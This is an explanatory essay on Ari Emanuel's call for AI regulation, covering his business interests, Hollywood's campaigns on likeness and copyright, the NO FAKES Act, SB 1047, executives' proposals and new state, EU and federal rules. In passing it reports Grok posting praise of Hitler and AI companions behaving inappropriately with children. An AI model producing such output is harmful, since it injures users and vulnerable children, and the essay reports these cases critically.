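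Emanuel also has a financial reason to oppose strict AI rules, because he is betting that AI will make live events more valuable. If he is right, rules that slowed AI down would delay his returns. His events company, MARI, reportedly raised around $2 billion when it launched in 2025. In August 2026 it agreed to buy ATG Entertainment, which runs 70 venues in the United States, Britain, Germany and Spain, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Ari Emanuel's Mari to Acquire ATG Entertainment*. He already ran two big live-sports businesses, UFC and WWE, when he spoke at Aspen, so his call for regulation went somewhat against his own interest, which makes it a bit more credible.

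His forecasts deserve more suspicion. When he predicts a three-day week with crowds looking for something to do, he is also giving the sales pitch for MARI. (The pitch only works if people with more free time still have money for tickets.)

Emanuel's interests don't show that he is wrong. People often have an interest in saying things that are true, and a claim about a tax filing is true or false whoever makes it. But an interest is a reason to check, as with his revenue figures, where both errors happened to favour the bid he was backing. It matters more when nobody can check the claim and the speaker is asking for trust, as with "If he's nervous, then we should be nervous."

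### Would he say the same about xAI?

Emanuel's argument applies to xAI at least as well as to OpenAI. Musk, unlike Altman, owns a large share of his AI company. He set up xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but it had dropped that status by May 2024, the month before Emanuel attacked OpenAI for leaving its nonprofit roots. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, for which the company apologised. xAI was reportedly losing huge amounts of cash when Musk's rocket company SpaceX agreed to take it over in February 2026 (Axios, *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test*, 2026). Losses that large create a lot of pressure to put revenue first.

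Emanuel didn't criticise xAI in his remarks at Aspen or on the bid. He may have done so elsewhere, but his actions suggest that he trusts Musk much more than Altman. The bid would have left the charity with a lot of cash but no say over OpenAI's technology, which would have passed to private investors led by the owner of a competing AI company. If the builders of AI can't be trusted to police themselves, moving OpenAI from Altman to Musk doesn't solve the problem, and Emanuel's argument would require the same regulation for both.

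## How does his call compare with what Hollywood and governments have sought?

Most of Hollywood's campaigning on AI deals with a different problem from the one Emanuel raised at Aspen. Actors, writers and musicians have mainly wanted control over their work, faces and voices, and payment for their use. Emanuel wanted limits on the people building the technology. A law can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. For example, an AI company could pay every novelist whose books it trained on and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

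The second demand gets less attention. Cheng (2026) points out in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask* that people talk a lot about AI safeguards in finance, health care and Hollywood, and less about oversight of the companies that build the models.

### Protecting work and likeness

Hollywood's writers went on strike in May 2023 and its actors followed in July, partly over AI. Both unions won contract terms on AI that autumn. Under the writers' contract, a studio can't treat AI output as a writer's work, can't make a writer use AI, and must tell a writer if any material it provides is AI-generated. The actors' contract requires a studio to get an actor's consent before it makes or uses a digital replica, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use.

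These contracts bind only the studios that signed them, so they don't limit what OpenAI or Google may build. The writers also left open whether anyone may train AI on their scripts. A strike works because studios need writers and actors, but the general public can't withhold anything comparable from an AI company.

Entertainers have also written many open letters. In April 2024, about 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish and Jon Bon Jovi, signed one that *Singers and stars try to pump the brakes on AI* (Berger, 2024) describes as a plea to tech companies, which amounts to asking for better self-regulation. *Hollywood vs. AI* (Siegler) reports that in 2025 more than 400 actors, film-makers and musicians wrote to the White House's science office instead. Google and OpenAI had been lobbying for more freedom to train on copyrighted material, and the signatories objected to what they called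 a "special government exemption" (The A.V. Club, *Hundreds of entertainers sign open letter calling for AI copyright protection*). They wanted the government to keep copyright law as it was, not to write new rules for AI. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that almost 800 creators signed another declaration in January 2026, which included the line "Stealing our work is not innovation".

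Emanuel's own agency, WME, confronted OpenAI more directly. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that can put real people into realistic scenes with sound. WME quickly told OpenAI that it was opting out all of its clients. Its chief digital officer, Chris Jacquemin, wrote to agents that artists should have a choice in "how their likeness is used", according to Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*. OpenAI had already said that Sora wouldn't generate recognizable public figures unless they opted in, but WME presumably didn't want to rely on that promise.

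OpenAI had a looser policy on copyrighted characters, which Sora could use unless the owner opted out. The app was soon producing characters from *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*. WME's rivals CAA and UTA also criticised the app, according to IQ Magazine's *Talent agencies hit out at OpenAI's Sora 2*. CAA called control, permission and compensation a "fundamental right" of the people whose work is involved, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. On 4 October, Altman promised owners more control over their characters and a share of revenue, but warned that some "edge cases" would still get through.

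OpenAI changed course in four days without any new law, which gives some support to the case for self-regulation. But agencies and studios had put pressure on it, and they had famous clients, valuable characters and the option of suing for copyright infringement. People who fear losing control of AI altogether have no similar way to put pressure on OpenAI.

### The NO FAKES Act

Hollywood's main request to Congress is the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal property right in their voice and visual likeness. Anyone who distributes an unauthorized digital replica would be liable, as would a platform that knowingly hosts one. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

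The main objection concerns free speech. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, Mullin argues in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* (2026) that the bill would make it easier to suppress lawful commentary and satire. A platform that doesn't make a good-faith effort to comply could face a penalty of up to $750,000 per work, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Taking down a lawful parody costs the platform almost nothing, so a cautious platform will remove anything doubtful. The sponsors have added a procedure for users to challenge removals, but it should help only those who notice the removal and take the time to object.

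In a New York Times essay on 21 November 2026, CAA's chief executive, Bryan Lourd, urged Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. He argued that existing copyright and licensing principles should extend to AI (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

Emanuel's agency, WME, and Altman's company, OpenAI, both endorse the bill, which is the only one on AI that WME is known to have backed. Both also supported the 2024 version, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Senators introduced that version about a month after Emanuel called Altman a con man. OpenAI may not be giving up much by supporting the bill. Among companies that make AI tools, it mainly targets services "primarily designed" to create unauthorized replicas, as PYMNTS puts it, which probably doesn't describe a general-purpose chatbot. The bill also wouldn't stop OpenAI from building a more capable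 chatbot.

### Limits on dangerous AI

Some entertainers have asked for limits on AI itself. More than 100 people in entertainment, including J.J. Abrams, Ava DuVernay and Jane Fonda, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

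Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that a smaller model could be just as dangerous. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make such rules. Musk had said California should probably pass it.

In October 2025, a broader group, including the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and the musician will.i.am, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists can make it safe and the public supports it. They accused tech companies of pursuing the technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent, according to Fortune (2025). Emanuel made a similar complaint at Aspen, but the group paired theirs with a specific demand.

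Gordon-Levitt has pressed the case for regulation more persistently than most entertainers. "Why should the companies building this technology not have to follow any laws?" he asked at a conference in December 2025. According to Fortune, he said that a company that takes the "high road" risks losing to a competitor that takes the low one, so good intentions aren't enough. Emanuel had not made this argument about competition. As an example of self-regulation failing, Gordon-Levitt said corporate ethicists had approved AI companions that behaved inappropriately with children.

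An investor or founder might answer, as Stephen Messer of the software company Collective[i] did from the audience, that privacy concerns wrecked the American facial-recognition industry and let China take the lead within six months. Gordon-Levitt replied that opponents of regulation tend to pick out bad laws to argue against all laws, and that there must be a middle ground. His reply is reasonable in general, but it doesn't help a legislator identify which AI rules would do too much harm.

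Gordon-Levitt also has a personal connection to this dispute through his wife, Tasha McCauley, one of the OpenAI directors who removed Altman in 2023. A Meta spokesperson brought up her time on the board when he criticised Meta. He also wants AI companies to pay the people whose work they train on, so he makes both of Hollywood's demands. By September 2026 he had gone beyond the middle ground, saying that because of how AI companies operate, "the law should be shutting them down" (quoted in Dodds, 2026, *‘The Law Should Be Shutting Them Down’*).

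### Did Emanuel sign or lobby for anything?

Emanuel has touched on both demands. In 2023 he thought writers and musicians would need protections, and at Aspen he wanted rails around AI in general. The public evidence of action by his companies concerns only the protections.

Besides WME's endorsement of the NO FAKES Act, a client listed as "Zuffa and Affiliates, formerly WME Group" (Zuffa is UFC's parent company) has reported lobbying Congress on piracy and copyright, including how copyright applies to AI. Its five reports show about $250,000 in spending, according to congress.wiki. Moschella's *Lobbying Report* (2025), another filing, covers combat sports and Endeavor's brands. It lists piracy, ticketing, boxing and visas, but not AI safety. The listed issues are ordinary concerns for a business that promotes fights and represents performers.

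It's unclear whether Emanuel signed any of the open letters. Press coverage doesn't appear to name him, but reporters usually list only a few of the hundreds of signatories. The most telling case is SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models that was already before California's legislature when he spoke at Aspen. Musk publicly supported it two months later. If Emanuel said anything publicly about it, the remark got little attention.

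### AI executives have asked for regulation too

Emanuel said at Aspen that many people in Silicon Valley dislike government intervention. Many investors did, but the heads of the biggest AI companies had already asked for it. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should create an agency to license the most capable models and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, testified at the same hearing and recalls in *Controlling AI* (Marcus, 2023) that Altman also supported his proposal for an international AI agency.

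That September, Senate leader Chuck Schumer asked a closed meeting of tech executives whether the government needed to regulate AI, and they all raised their hands, according to *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023). Agreeing was easy because a raised hand didn't commit anyone to a particular law. Within a week, investors were warning that regulation would stifle the industry or drive it overseas.

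By July 2026, three executives had put more detailed proposals in writing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares them:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A federal agency could block the release of a model from its first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers the model of FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first and could become compulsory.
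- Altman proposes a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and would use access to models and markets to make them comply.

All three executives accept outside testing of frontier models, but they disagree about who should have the final say. Only Amodei's plan clearly lets a government agency overrule a company from the start. Under Hassabis's plan, a company could at first ignore a bad review. Musk praised Hassabis's plan, so if Emanuel still follows Musk's views, he might support the plan that initially requires the least of companies.

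So Emanuel and Altman agree that AI needs regulation, but they disagree about who should write the rules and who can enforce them against a company that objects. Marcus dealt with this better than Emanuel did. He sat close to Altman throughout the hearing and judged him at least partly sincere, but thought his sincerity didn't matter because others, such as Microsoft's chief executive, could still decide to race ahead. Marcus wanted governments to approve any widely used AI system only after its developer had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks, with independent audits after release. That would have answered Emanuel's complaint that developers had "done the calculation" for themselves.

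### The case for self-regulation

Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, said in 2023 that he would much rather have AI companies define "reasonable boundaries", because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. "There's no one in the government who could get it right," he added, as quoted in Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*.

Schmidt had a point about expertise, since AI companies pay far more than governments do and can study their newest models months before anyone else sees them. Emanuel partly agreed, conceding that the government hadn't performed well. But Al-Sibai replies that the companies have a clear conflict of interest, and expertise doesn't remove it, because an engineer who knows exactly how dangerous a model is may still work for someone who needs to sell it.

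Regulators in other industries face the same problem. Boeing knows more about its aircraft than the FAA does, so the FAA requires it to hand over test results. The FAA also let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would therefore probably need its own experts as well as the companies' data. Schmidt's argument justifies consulting the companies, but it is a poor reason to let them make the final decisions.

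Schmidt seems to have changed his position. In July 2026, he and more than 200 others signed a letter asking policymakers to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### Regulatory capture

If AI companies help to design their own regulator, that regulator may end up serving them, which economists call regulatory capture. Strict rules can also protect large companies from competition. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification process, which would be much harder for a startup.

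Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, takes this worry further in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She says AI companies want a new regulator just for AI, a ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, and immunity from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. In her view, an industry can control a new regulator far more easily than an old one. She would rather strengthen existing laws and spread enforcement among state attorneys general, whistleblowers and private lawsuits, so that a company that captured one federal agency would still face the other enforcers.

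Spreading out enforcement is a good defence against capture, and it suits someone like Emanuel who distrusts both the companies and the government. Teachout's confidence in lawsuits is less convincing. She argues that investors won't fund products with a high risk of liability, but many have kept funding AI companies whose chief executives warn of catastrophe.

*Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman and Amodei both supported a coordinated slowdown among leading AI companies, and that Amodei said some of the coordination might need an antitrust exemption. Teachout replies that companies can share safety information without one, but agreeing to slow down is different from sharing information. A law could slow every company down without a private deal between rivals, though President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown at the time.

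### Do the new rules take the decision away from companies?

Emanuel's distrust implies that AI rules should be judged by whether they let anyone outside an AI company stop it from releasing a model. American states, the European Union and the federal government have all acted since he spoke at Aspen, and their rules differ greatly in this respect.

| Rule | Main provisions | Who decides on release? |
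|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Companies publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours; fines reach $1 million for a first violation | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | The company, with an outside check on its safety work |
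| EU AI Act, with new enforcement powers since August 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict sales and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company at first, but the Commission can overrule it |
| US federal framework, June 2026 | Companies may give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release | The company, on paper |

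The three state laws, which The Paypers compares in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), mostly require companies to explain how they handle safety. Each company writes its own safety framework, so it could write a weak one and follow it. SB 1047 would have gone further by banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a public framework. In September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating California's law, according to Kahn. Two years earlier, a company that ignored its own safety policy might have faced bad publicity, but no law specifically required it to follow that policy.

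Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits would help with Toner's complaint about relying on Altman for information. An auditor can report that a company is breaking its own rules, but someone with more power would have to make the company stop.

Among written laws, the EU's comes closest to passing the test. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, but the Commission can restrict it afterwards, as The Next Web explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Restricting a model after release works for harms that build up slowly, but it may come too late if the model does serious damage in its first week or if anyone can download its weights.

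The American federal framework looks weakest on paper, because it is voluntary and the order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

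The federal government has therefore shown that it can overrule an AI company, which none of the state laws provides for. But officials improvised both interventions, whereas Emanuel had called for "really long thought". They had no public standard that a company could try to meet or a court could easily apply, and an administration with that much discretion could be lenient with its friends.
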